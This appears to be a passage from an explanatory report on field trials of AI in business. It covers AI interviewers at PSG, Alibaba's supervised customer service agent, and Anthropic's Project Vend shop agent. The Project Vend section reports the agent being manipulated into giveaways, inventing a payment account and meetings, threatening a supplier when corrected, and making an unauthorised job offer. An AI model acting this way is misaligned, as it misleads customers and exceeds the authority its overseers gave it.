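Sales can also be too noisy to show a real difference. Only 4,811 of the 1.2 million products in the advertising trial sold at all, so the confidence interval for sales includes zero. But views and clicks fell by far more than chance could explain. Sales data alone would have left open the possibility that the AI titles were as good as the human ones.

Some good work, such as successfully contesting a chargeback, saves the seller money without increasing sales. The 15% improvement may not be good for everyone, since some of the customers who lost their disputes may have had a fair complaint.

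### Quality that customers notice later

A chatbot can raise sales by giving good answers or by telling people whatever makes them buy. The retailer didn't share any conversations, to protect privacy and confidentiality, so Fang and colleagues couldn't check whether the chatbot's answers were true. Instead, they looked at returns over the following year and at customers' ratings.

Returns fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and 11.4% for the marketing messages, which is some evidence that misleading text did not cause those sales. Similarly, in another trial, an AI assistant raised sales by 3% and cut returns by 12.55%, again compared with no assistant (Nordqvist, 2026, *An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment*).

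The evidence for the retailer's chatbot is much weaker. Only 3,076 customers in its trial bought anything, and the effect on their return rate could be anywhere from a 9% decrease to a 13% increase. Ratings were slightly better, but only about 1,000 customers left one. The average buyer spent $27, and a customer misled about such a small purchase might keep it and shop elsewhere next time. Fang and colleagues had no data on repeat purchases.

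A longer trial could measure this. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, plan to analyse one in which a large technology company gave AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support staff over several quarters. The outcomes include customer satisfaction and repeat business. Each customer dealt only with staff who had the tools or only with staff who didn't, so Bloom and Moore can link customers' later behaviour to the AI.

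### Who chose the uses

The seven uses are a broad test for one firm, but not a representative sample of its work. Managers wanted uses that would pay off, so they chose them for technical feasibility, cost and expected sales, whereas the experts who selected tasks for the US military wanted to represent the job. Even gains in all seven would therefore not show that AI could do most of the retailer's work. All seven consist mainly of reading, writing or translating text, and the trials did not cover logistics, stock control or pricing.

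By 2025 the retailer was using AI in more than 60 parts of its business. This suggests breadth, but the count doesn't show what share of the firm's work uses AI, and the retailer hasn't published trial results for the uses outside these seven trials. A stronger study would test AI on a random sample of all the firm's regular tasks and report every result, including the tasks for which nobody could get the AI to work.

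Managers may also overlook uses for AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it than the others. A firm's own list of uses can therefore be too short, as well as too favourable to AI because it contains the most promising ones.

The seven trials are also limited because the retailer built a separate application for each use. Success would show that AI technology is widely useful, but not that any one system is general. Nilsson's employment test has the same weakness.

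### Later trials with several tasks

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies many uses of AI together. In 2024 a Chinese e-commerce platform gave all its sellers a set of ready-made AI applications. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adopters increased their monthly sales by 51.6% relative to similar sellers that didn't adopt. This is far larger than any effect in the seven trials, but the sellers chose whether to adopt. Ambitious sellers may have been more likely to use the AI and also more likely to grow without it. Barwick and colleagues use matching and a second statistical method to address this, but neither is as reliable as random assignment.

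Two newer trials do randomise, but neither has published results. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT company in India to work with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one. The trial had 14 programming tasks, which the AI models also attempted alone. The researchers had removed any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt. This leaves more room to see what people contribute, but makes the AI's solo score a poor guide to how much of the company's programming it could do. The no-AI baseline is also partly assumed, because employees who couldn't code always got AI and the researchers set their score without it to zero.

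In *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, Wu and Zhu (2026) test whether an AI that does single tasks well can also handle several at once, which the retailer's separate trials could not show. They compare an AI agent with human agents at a customer service company on enquiries that combine different numbers of tasks, from giving accurate product information to persuading a customer to buy. Hired students play the customers and don't know whether they are talking to a person or the AI. Wu and Zhu planned to send 654 enquiries to the AI and 574 to people, with three human agents on duty at a time, so the result may depend a good deal on who those agents were.

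## AI interviewers and 70,000 job applicants

The retailer's chatbot showed its largest gain over a group that got no service. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a harder test, which compared AI with the people who normally did the work. PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, had an AI voice agent interview some applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, while its recruiters interviewed others. The AI conducted its interviews without supervision, but it did no other part of a recruiter's job, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

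### How the trial worked

PSG received 70,884 applications from 64,556 people between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned 59.8% of the eligible applications to the AI, 20.2% to a human interviewer and 20.0% to a choice between the two. *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), written before the trial began, explains that PSG set these shares. It also lists job offers, job starts and retention as outcomes, so the researchers couldn't pick flattering ones afterwards.

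Recruiters and the AI, called Anna, used the same interview guide, with up to 14 topics, including the applicant's commute, motivation, education, work history, expected pay and availability. Both could adapt their follow-up questions, for example to ask about a gap in employment. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Anna began by telling applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision.

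Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview recording, transcript and test scores, and decided whether to make an offer.

Recruiters always knew when the AI had done the interview, because they reviewed only the AI's interviews and their own. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the AI interviewer with the effect of recruiters judging a recording of someone they had never talked to. Another group, in which one recruiter interviewed and a different one decided, would have separated these effects. The setting also differed for the quarter of applicants who walked into a recruitment centre, since recruiters met them in person and the AI spoke to them by phone.

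### Offers, starts and retention

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) emphasises relative gains: 12% for offers, 18% for starts and 17% for retention. In percentage points the gains are much smaller, because fewer than one applicant in ten got an offer. The table uses the counts in the paper's August 2025 draft, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from them.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points | Relative difference |
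|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) | +17% |

These figures include everyone assigned to each group, so applicants who hung up on the AI still count in its results. The researchers set no non-inferiority margin, but the AI would meet any margin on these three outcomes because each interval lies above zero.

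Per 1,000 applicants, the AI group had about 10.4 more offers and 9.9 more starts than the human group. In the human group, only 65% of offers led to a start, and at that rate the extra offers would have produced about seven extra starts. This suggests that the increase in starts wasn't only due to recruiters becoming more lenient with the AI's applicants and making more offers.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73.1% of the AI group started the job, compared with 68.8% of the human group. This comparison is weaker than those in the table because people accepted offers after the random assignment, so the two sets of accepters may differ in other ways. The gap is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis adds controls and allows for similar outcomes among applicants with the same recruiter.

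About 82% of people who started the job were still there a month later, whether AI or a human had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes retention as 6% higher among people who had started, but that figure is for people who had accepted an offer, some of whom never turned up.

### Later events as the measure of quality

These results measure whether new employees came to work, so nobody had to grade the interviews. GDPval's scores, by contrast, depend on graders who often disagreed. Attendance also matters to employers, while a high mark for interviewing technique might not.

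But turning up for a month is a low bar for an employee. The 2026 version of the paper adds that applicants interviewed by the AI were no less productive once hired, with no significant difference on any of three performance measures. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that only some of the hires had performance records and that the three measures covered different sets of workers and months. The result is reassuring, but the partial records make it weaker evidence than the figures for job starts.

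A month is also a short time in call centres, where up to 60% of workers leave each year, by one US estimate. The trial couldn't follow the applicants whom recruiters rejected, so it can't show how many good ones each method missed.

### What recruiters had predicted

After the trial, 173 PSG recruiters answered a survey that asked them to predict its results. Most were pessimistic:

| Compared with human-led interviews, AI-led interviews would lead to | Lower | Equal | Higher |
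|---|---|---|---|
| Offer rates | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Retention | 48% | 39% | 13% |

In addition, 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. Only about one in seven correctly predicted the direction of either result.

Of the 173 recruiters, 133 had already evaluated interviews by this AI, and their decisions were more favourable to it than their predictions. Among the 61 recruiters who had at least 25 applicants from each group, 69% made offers to a larger share of the applicants the AI interviewed than of their own. The recruiters may have been pessimistic because they remembered the crashes and awkward conversations better than the ordinary interviews. They may also have disliked the idea of the AI succeeding, since only 12% thought AI would be mostly good for them personally. An employer that relied on its recruiters' opinion would probably have dropped a system that worked.

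### What the AI drew out of applicants

The AI covered 6.8 of the 14 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, twice the share for human-led ones. Applicants interviewed by the AI had more back-and-forth exchanges, used a richer vocabulary, gave fewer short acknowledgements such as "okay", and asked fewer questions. In the human-led interviews, applicants who had more exchanges and used a richer vocabulary were more likely to get an offer, while those who gave more short acknowledgements and asked more questions were less likely to get one. Recruiters were slightly better than the AI at getting applicants to speak in complex sentences, Jabarian says in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*.

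The 2026 version calls the AI's advantage "controlled variance". The AI's interviews were more alike in structure than the recruiters', but still responded to what each applicant said. If recruiters each skip different topics, two applicants' interviews will differ partly because of who interviewed them, and using a single AI removes much of that variation.

This is a plausible explanation, but the trial randomised only the interviewer, not the number of topics or the style of conversation. Short interviews may be associated with rejection because recruiters end interviews early once they have ruled out an applicant. A recruiter who learns in the second minute that an applicant lives too far away has no reason to ask about the other topics. The number of topics also no longer predicts offers once the analysis includes test scores and other controls.

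A simpler reason for some of the extra offers may be that the AI screened out fewer applicants during the interview. In the transcripts, recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, while the AI did so in 7%. More borderline applicants may therefore have continued to the test, where some did well enough to be hired. Consistent with this, applicants in the AI group who took the English test scored slightly lower on average (3.15 out of 6, compared with 3.24).

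### How recruiters used the interviews

Recruiters scored each interview as poor, medium or good. Among walk-in applicants, for whom scoring was mandatory, they rated 28% of their own interviews poor but only 15% of the AI's. The share they rated good was nearly the same, so the difference was mostly that the AI had fewer poor interviews and more medium ones.

Recruiters relied less on interview scores when the AI conducted the interview. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points for interviews done by recruiters and 7.1 points for those done by the AI. The effect of the English test score appeared to rise from 11.5 points to 13.7, though that change is less certain. Reliance on interview scores fell most among recruiters who said they valued interviews above tests.

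### Refusals, satisfaction and choice

About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the AI had a technical failure. Ordinary telephone faults ended another 11%, about the same share as in recruiters' interviews.

Applicants who answered a survey were about equally satisfied with AI and human interviewers, though they found the AI less natural. Their average likelihood of recommending the company was 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI and 6.0% of those interviewed by a human, but the human figure comes from only about 20 people. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and people who had hung up on the AI may have been less likely to complete it.

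When PSG let applicants choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. That doesn't mean 78% would rather talk to a machine, because the invitation said they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience but would have to fit in with a human recruiter's availability. The AI also phoned applicants who didn't respond, explained how it worked and then asked which they preferred.

Applicants who picked the AI did slightly worse on both tests. In a follow-up study with the same company, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi examine how an employer could use that information. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, their model predicts that employers who take the choice into account make better hires, which leaves weaker applicants worse off.

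### Savings per interview and delays for the firm

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a recruiter in the Philippines costs $2.48. Their low, middle and high estimates for the AI are $1.30, $2.06 and $3.03. These are approximations based partly on another supplier's public prices, not figures from PSG's accounts. They also assume a one-off setup cost of $10,000, so the AI pays for itself after:

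Number of interviews = $10,000 ÷ (cost of a human interview − cost of an AI interview)

At the low price, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews, and at the middle price after about 23,800. At the high price, it never pays for itself in the Philippines, although it would where recruiters earn more.

If a recruiter had to repeat the 12% of AI interviews that ended in refusal or technical failure, the saving at the low price would fall from $1.18 to about $0.88 per interview. The estimate also omits any extra time recruiters need to review interviews they didn't conduct. If this extra time cost half as much as conducting an interview, there would be no saving.

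Better hiring results could be worth more to PSG than cheaper interviews. For every 1,000 applicants, the AI would save at most $1,180, even if all of them completed an interview. It would also lead to about ten more people starting jobs, which would be worth more than the savings if PSG earns more than about $120 for each extra starter.

The AI didn't make hiring faster. It could call at any hour, and among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median wait for an interview fell from about 12 hours to 8. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because applicants now had to wait for a recruiter to review the recording. The whole process, from application to first day at work, took 22 days with the AI and 19 without it, although that difference is only borderline significant. Such delays are risky for PSG because good applicants often apply to several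 recruiting firms at once. PSG would have to speed up the reviews to benefit from the faster interviews.

### One task in one kind of recruitment

The trial is strong evidence that an AI can conduct this kind of interview at least as well as professional recruiters. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of a recruiter's job, because people still weighed the interview against the test, decided whom to hire and matched applicants to openings. In January 2026, Jabarian's personal website listed a trial of automated hiring decisions that was still being designed.

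The interviews were also unusually suitable for AI. They followed a guide, were for entry-level jobs and took place thousands of times a month in one country, with applicants mostly in their twenties. Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured, high-volume recruitment for now. No 14-topic guide would cover what matters in choosing a finance director, and an employer that hires one every ten years couldn't learn much from counting who stays.

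An independent replication would be valuable, because PSG supplied the data and Jabarian became its unpaid Chief AI Economist after the trial ended. None seems to have appeared yet. Two related studies test other parts of the process. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded interviews and AI assessment of applicants, which is closer to the part that PSG left to people. It finds that human recruiters' assessments show several cognitive biases that the AI's don't.

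In *Better Together* (2025), the AI interview was added to the hiring process rather than replacing a human interview. The researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. The study had no human-interview group, so it is unclear how many would have dropped out anyway. But an employer that required such an interview could lose most of its applicants before a recruiter saw them.

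## AI customer service under human supervision at Alibaba

In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomised trial on Taobao, its main online marketplace, of an AI agent that answered customers while a human worker watched and could take over at any moment. This was closer supervision than at PSG, where recruiters reviewed the AI's interviews only after the applicant had hung up. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One of the paper's five authors works for Alibaba.

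The trial involved 647 customer service workers, who answer customers by text message and earn a fee for each chat. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with the AI and 345 to work without it. Workers in the AI group supervised the AI on a small set of standard enquiries and answered all other chats themselves. The AI was in use for 17 days. Wang and colleagues also had data from the two weeks before, when nobody had the AI, so they could compare how much each group's results changed. They analysed 680,676 chats in total.

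### One chat from start to finish

Alibaba first classified each chat as eligible or ineligible for the AI. Eligible chats were about standard problems that the AI might resolve alone. The AI, based on a large language model, identified the problem from the customer's order and chat history, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution. It and the human workers followed the same decision trees, which set out replies and actions for common situations.

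Two programs monitored the conversation, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond what the AI could do. Either could escalate the chat to the supervisor. The supervisor could also step in unprompted, and had to finish any chat they took over.

In one example from the paper, a customer paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The AI guessed that the customer was asking about a closed transaction, then apologised. After receiving a screenshot of the refund, it replied that the payment had gone through and nothing was wrong. A human worker then took over, checked the order number, found that a service fee was missing from the refund request and arranged to return the remaining 55. The customer confirmed that the money had arrived. Of the nine rounds of messages, the AI handled three and the worker six.

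If the customer had believed the AI and left, the chat would have counted as one that the AI finished by itself, even if the problem remained unsolved. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Repeat contact is common even with human service, since 43% of all chats in the data led to another contact.

### How much of the job the AI did

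Alibaba gave the AI 11,507 chats, and it finished about 35% of them without escalation. But only 5.8% of all chats were eligible, so the AI completed about 2% of the total. The 5.8% is an average over the study, but Wang and colleagues say that eligible chats made up less than 10% of total volume at the time, so the AI's share can't have been much above 3%.

The percentages in this table use the paper's breakdown of chats by type of problem.

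| Chats counted | Share the AI finished alone |
|---|---|
| Payment questions given to the AI | 46% |
| All chats given to the AI | 35% |
| After-sales problems given to the AI | 8% |
| All chats, eligible or not | 2% |

Alibaba could have raised its success rate from 35% to 46% by making only payment questions eligible, but the AI would have finished about a quarter fewer chats. Companies can raise a success rate this way without improving the AI, so they need to report the eligibility rule alongside the rate.

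The after-sales figure is more worrying for economic generality. After-sales problems, such as returns and refunds, made up nearly half of Taobao's chats but only about an eighth of those given to the AI. The AI was presumably given the most standard ones and still finished only one in twelve. If Alibaba had given it the rest, its success rate would probably have fallen.

The 2% makes automation in general look slightly worse than it is, because customers normally reached a worker only after an older, rule-based chatbot had failed to help them. That chatbot had already handled some of the easiest enquiries.

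### Faster chats and lower ratings

Both groups received eligible chats, and the control workers answered theirs without AI. Comparing the two groups is much fairer than comparing the AI's chats with everything else the workers did. The table shows the effect of having the AI, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
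|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15.5% (−21 to −10) | −1.8% (−3.1 to −0.4) | −3.1% (−4.5 to −1.8) |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | +0.06 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Repeat contacts, in percentage points | +2.3 (−0.6 to 5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) | +0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) |

Wang and colleagues report that eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a 15.5% reduction. Ratings fell by 0.412 points, a large drop compared with the average rating of 3.57, although customers rated only 17% of chats.

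The day-by-day analysis found no significant change in repeat contacts, but this result is not fully reassuring. On eligible chats, the AI and its supervisors would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis hour by hour, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points in repeat contacts on eligible chats.

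The time saved didn't obviously cut Alibaba's costs during the trial either, because workers earned their fee for an eligible chat even if the AI did all of it. To benefit, Alibaba would have to lower the fee or have each worker take more chats. The number of chats workers had open at once did not change.

### The supervisors' other work

Treated workers also got better ratings on ineligible chats, which the AI never touched. Because these were 94% of the total, a small gain on them outweighed the large loss on the rest:

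0.942 × 0.091 − 0.058 × 0.412 ≈ +0.06 points per chat

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to attention. Workers had about three chats open at a time and switched between them. When the AI handled some of their other chats, treated workers switched away from an ineligible chat slightly less often and spent six seconds less away from it, compared with an average of 213 seconds per chat.

That explanation makes sense, but the gain is surprisingly large for so little help. Workers handled roughly 45 chats a day, of which two or three were eligible, so the AI finished only about one chat per worker per day. The gain is smaller in the hour-by-hour analysis, at 0.058 points. Pay may have contributed, since the paper describes a quality bonus for ineligible chats but only a volume payment for eligible ones. Workers would have had good reason to give any spare attention to the chats with a bonus.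 A company that pays its staff differently might not see the same effect.

### When a person took over

Wang and colleagues grouped the AI's chats by how they ended. They matched each one to a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone, using 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, how upset and hurried the customer's first message seemed, and the worker's previous record. The effects below are relative to these matched chats, and the changes in length are again converted from logarithms.

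| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts, in points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 | −0.86 |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44% | +21% | +0.4 | −0.01 |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3.2 | −0.52 |

Technical escalations, where the customer wanted something the AI couldn't provide and a person provided it, went well apart from taking longer. Ratings were the same as when a person had been there from the start. Emotional escalations, where the software detected frustration or doubts about the service, did much worse on every measure.

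Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and effort. The software usually escalated emotional cases late in the conversation, when the customer was already annoyed. Workers who took over these chats sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten after other escalations. A language model that scored the transcripts also rated workers lower in these chats on seeking information, offering solutions and taking the initiative, though not on empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard because they think the chat is beyond saving, a form of learned helplessness. When workers chose to step in themselves, they did so earlier and put in about as much effort as after technical escalations.

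The evidence on types of escalation is weaker than the overall results because Alibaba randomised the workers, not the type of escalation. The matching uses what was known when the chat began, but a chat became an emotional escalation because of what happened later. The comparison is therefore between customers who got frustrated and customers who mostly didn't, and some of the frustrated ones would have been just as unhappy with a person. Workers also chose when to step in and may have picked the chats they thought they could rescue.

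The effort gap of one message may not mean that workers gave up, because a late takeover also leaves less of the conversation to have. Ratings fell by 0.52 points in worker-initiated escalations and 0.93 in emotional ones, but this apparent benefit of stepping in early could be due to chance. The gap in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is too large to be due to chance.

Selection should have raised the AI's ratings in the chats it finished alone, since these ran smoothly enough that nobody intervened. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than matched human chats. Weighted by their number, these chats account for more than 60% of the fall in ratings on eligible chats, while emotional escalations account for roughly a fifth. Better takeovers would therefore fix only a small part of the problem. Repeat contacts were no more common after the AI finished a chat, so Wang and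 colleagues suspect that customers disliked how it communicated rather than what it did for them.

### Separating the AI from its supervisor

The randomised comparison is between a team of an AI, two monitoring programs and a person, and a person working alone. It can't show how the AI would do by itself on eligible chats, because people intervened in 65% of them. The chats the AI finished alone don't show this either, because they exclude the hard ones.

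A larger trial could separate these effects by randomly assigning eligible chats to additional arms:

- The AI keeps every chat to the end, and customers who still need help start a new one with a person. This would measure the AI alone.
- The software can escalate chats, but no worker watches. Comparing this arm with the original arrangement would show what human monitoring adds.
- A person starts the chat and passes it to a colleague at the point where the AI would have escalated it. Customers dislike being passed around, and this would show how much of the damage comes from the handover itself.
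- The software escalates at the first hint of frustration. If timing is the reason emotional escalations go badly, ratings should improve.

Another group of workers could have their eligible chats sent elsewhere and supervise nothing. If they did as well on their other chats as the treated workers, the benefit came from having fewer customers, and any other way of reducing the workload would have worked too. A third group could supervise full-time. Wang and colleagues expect full-time supervisors to notice frustration sooner, but to lose touch with ordinary customer service and suffer from constantly dealing with annoyed customers.

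These arms would not show how much of the job the AI could learn to do. The AI would also have to attempt a random sample of ineligible chats, since eligibility was only Alibaba's judgement of what the AI could handle. Some customers would get worse service, but a company could begin with problems that are cheap to fix, or reduce supervision in planned stages, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions.

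Alibaba has also tested an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that chats got shorter and average ratings rose, with no significant change in repeat contacts. But for the workers with the best previous ratings, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Customers evidently don't object to all text written by AI. However, the assistant worked on after-sales problems, whereas the agent mostly finished payment questions, so the difference in ratings can't be attributed to supervision alone.

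### Customer service agents since 2024

Alibaba developed the agent in May 2024, and companies now report that AI resolves far more enquiries without a person. Their percentages also depend on which enquiries are counted. Airbnb (2026) announced that its assistant resolved over 40% of issues without a human agent in the first quarter of 2026, counting only guests who contacted support through the assistant. CX Dive (2026), a trade publication, reported that in the second quarter the assistant resolved nearly 45% of the enquiries that started with it. Fortune (2026) gave the same 45% as a share of "user inquiries", without limiting it to those that started with the assistant.

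The share of all support issues was lower. Analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) put it at 33% in the second quarter and about 40% in the third, an improvement of about seven points. If both second-quarter figures are right, roughly three-quarters of issues began with the assistant. Comparing the 45% with the later 40% would wrongly suggest that the AI had got worse, because the two figures measure different things.

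The 40% of all issues resolved by AI at Airbnb is about 20 times the share that Alibaba's agent finished in 2024. Some of the difference must come from the customers, because a guest changing a reservation has different needs from a shopper seeking a refund, and Taobao's old chatbot had already handled some easy cases. Better AI is still the most likely reason for most of the difference. The analysts also credit AI with most of a 17% fall in Airbnb's support cost per booking over a year, which suggests that AI is replacing paid work and not just turning customers away.

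These reports have no control group, so they can't show whether people would have resolved the same issues better. In Alibaba's trial, the AI finished thousands of chats with no detectable rise in repeat contacts, but a company that looked only at those numbers would have missed how much less customers liked the service.

The payment company Klarna did report on customer satisfaction. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces Klarna's 2024 announcement that its assistant had handled two-thirds of chats in its first month, with satisfaction "on par with human agents" and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. Klarna doesn't say in the announcement whether chats were randomly assigned, so human agents may have scored no higher than the assistant only because they got harder chats. CX Dive reported that in 2025 Klarna still gave the two-thirds figure but was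 also recruiting people for "empathy, expertise, and real conversations".

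## Project Vend: an AI running a small shop

A customer service agent that gives a bad answer in one chat can start afresh in the next, but a shopkeeper who wastes money on Monday has less to spend on stock on Tuesday. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop for about a month. The agent, which they nicknamed Claudius, was a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

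The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office consisted of a small fridge, baskets on top of it, and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, reproduces part of the agent's instructions. Anthropic told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

### What the agent did and what people did

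| Part of the job | Claudius | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Chose products, searched the web for suppliers, decided when to reorder | Delivered the goods and filled the shelves |
| Suppliers | Wrote to wholesalers | Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler |
| Prices | Set them in the checkout system | Haggled, as customers |
| Customers | Answered requests and complaints on Slack, the office chat program | Stepped in when a deal went badly wrong |
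| Money | Tracked the balance and projected cash flow | Checked each purchase before it went through |
| Records | Kept its own notes | Built the note-taking tools |

Claudius's e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails, and nobody told the agent that its wholesaler was Andon Labs. The agent also had no direct access to a payment method. This is intermediate autonomy at most on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since Claudius made most decisions alone but relied on people for a critical one.

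### A month of losses

The shop clearly lost money, though Anthropic published a chart of its net value instead of full accounts, and the text gives no totals. The steepest fall in net value came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought many and sold them for less than it had paid.

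Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

Employees persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes and some free items. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days. Such a discount can eliminate a shop's profit margin. If a shop prices its items 30% above cost and then takes 25% off for nearly everyone, an item that cost the shop $10 sells for $9.75.

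For a time, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. But it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it set up a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. It also refused orders for sensitive items.

### How small errors grew

Errors in running a shop carry over into later decisions, unlike errors in a benchmark of separate tasks. After Claudius gave some customers a discount code, others cited it to argue that Claudius should lower prices it had already quoted them. A careless quote for a metal cube led to a bulk purchase, which left the shop with stock it could sell only at a loss.

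Suppose a shop starts with $1,000, spends it all on stock and sells the stock for 10% less than it cost. If the shopkeeper notices the mistake then, the shop has lost $100, but if the shopkeeper keeps spending all the money on new stock and selling it at the same percentage loss, the shop has $590 left after five rounds. A shop that made 10% each round would have $1,611.

Limited memory makes this worse for an AI. A language model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and the records from a month of shopkeeping don't fit. Claudius had to rely on notes, so a false entry could mislead it long after the original conversation was no longer in its context window.

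On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent a series of e-mails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with that team, at which it had learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Claudius then returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

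### New models, tools and a chief executive

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the second phase, describes a much better business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. The report again presents its results in charts. Anthropic admits that the business still couldn't reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

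Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the old model. Claudius also got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory system now showed what each item had cost, which should make it harder to sell at a loss by accident.

Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and sold custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

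The shop's results under Seymour Cash, its AI chief executive, show why a single indicator can mislead. After Seymour Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than discounts do. On a $20 item, a 25% discount costs $5 and a full refund costs $20. Seymour Cash also approved Claudius's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared many of the blind spots it was supposed to correct.

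Anthropic gives more credit to a checklist that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Anthropic also credits better prompts, the research tools, and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius.

These judgements are plausible, but nobody tested the changes separately. Anthropic altered the setup continuously, so there is no clear boundary between the phases. Employees were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

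### Rescues

People still had to step in several times to protect the business from its agents' mistakes. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to make the offer and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to reverse the decision.

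Anthropic also lent the agent to the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where reporters tested the setups from both phases. According to Futurism, the agent started there with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the business went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock. Profit earned from colleagues who no longer try to cheat the agent may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do with customers who are just starting to try.

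### What the profit can show

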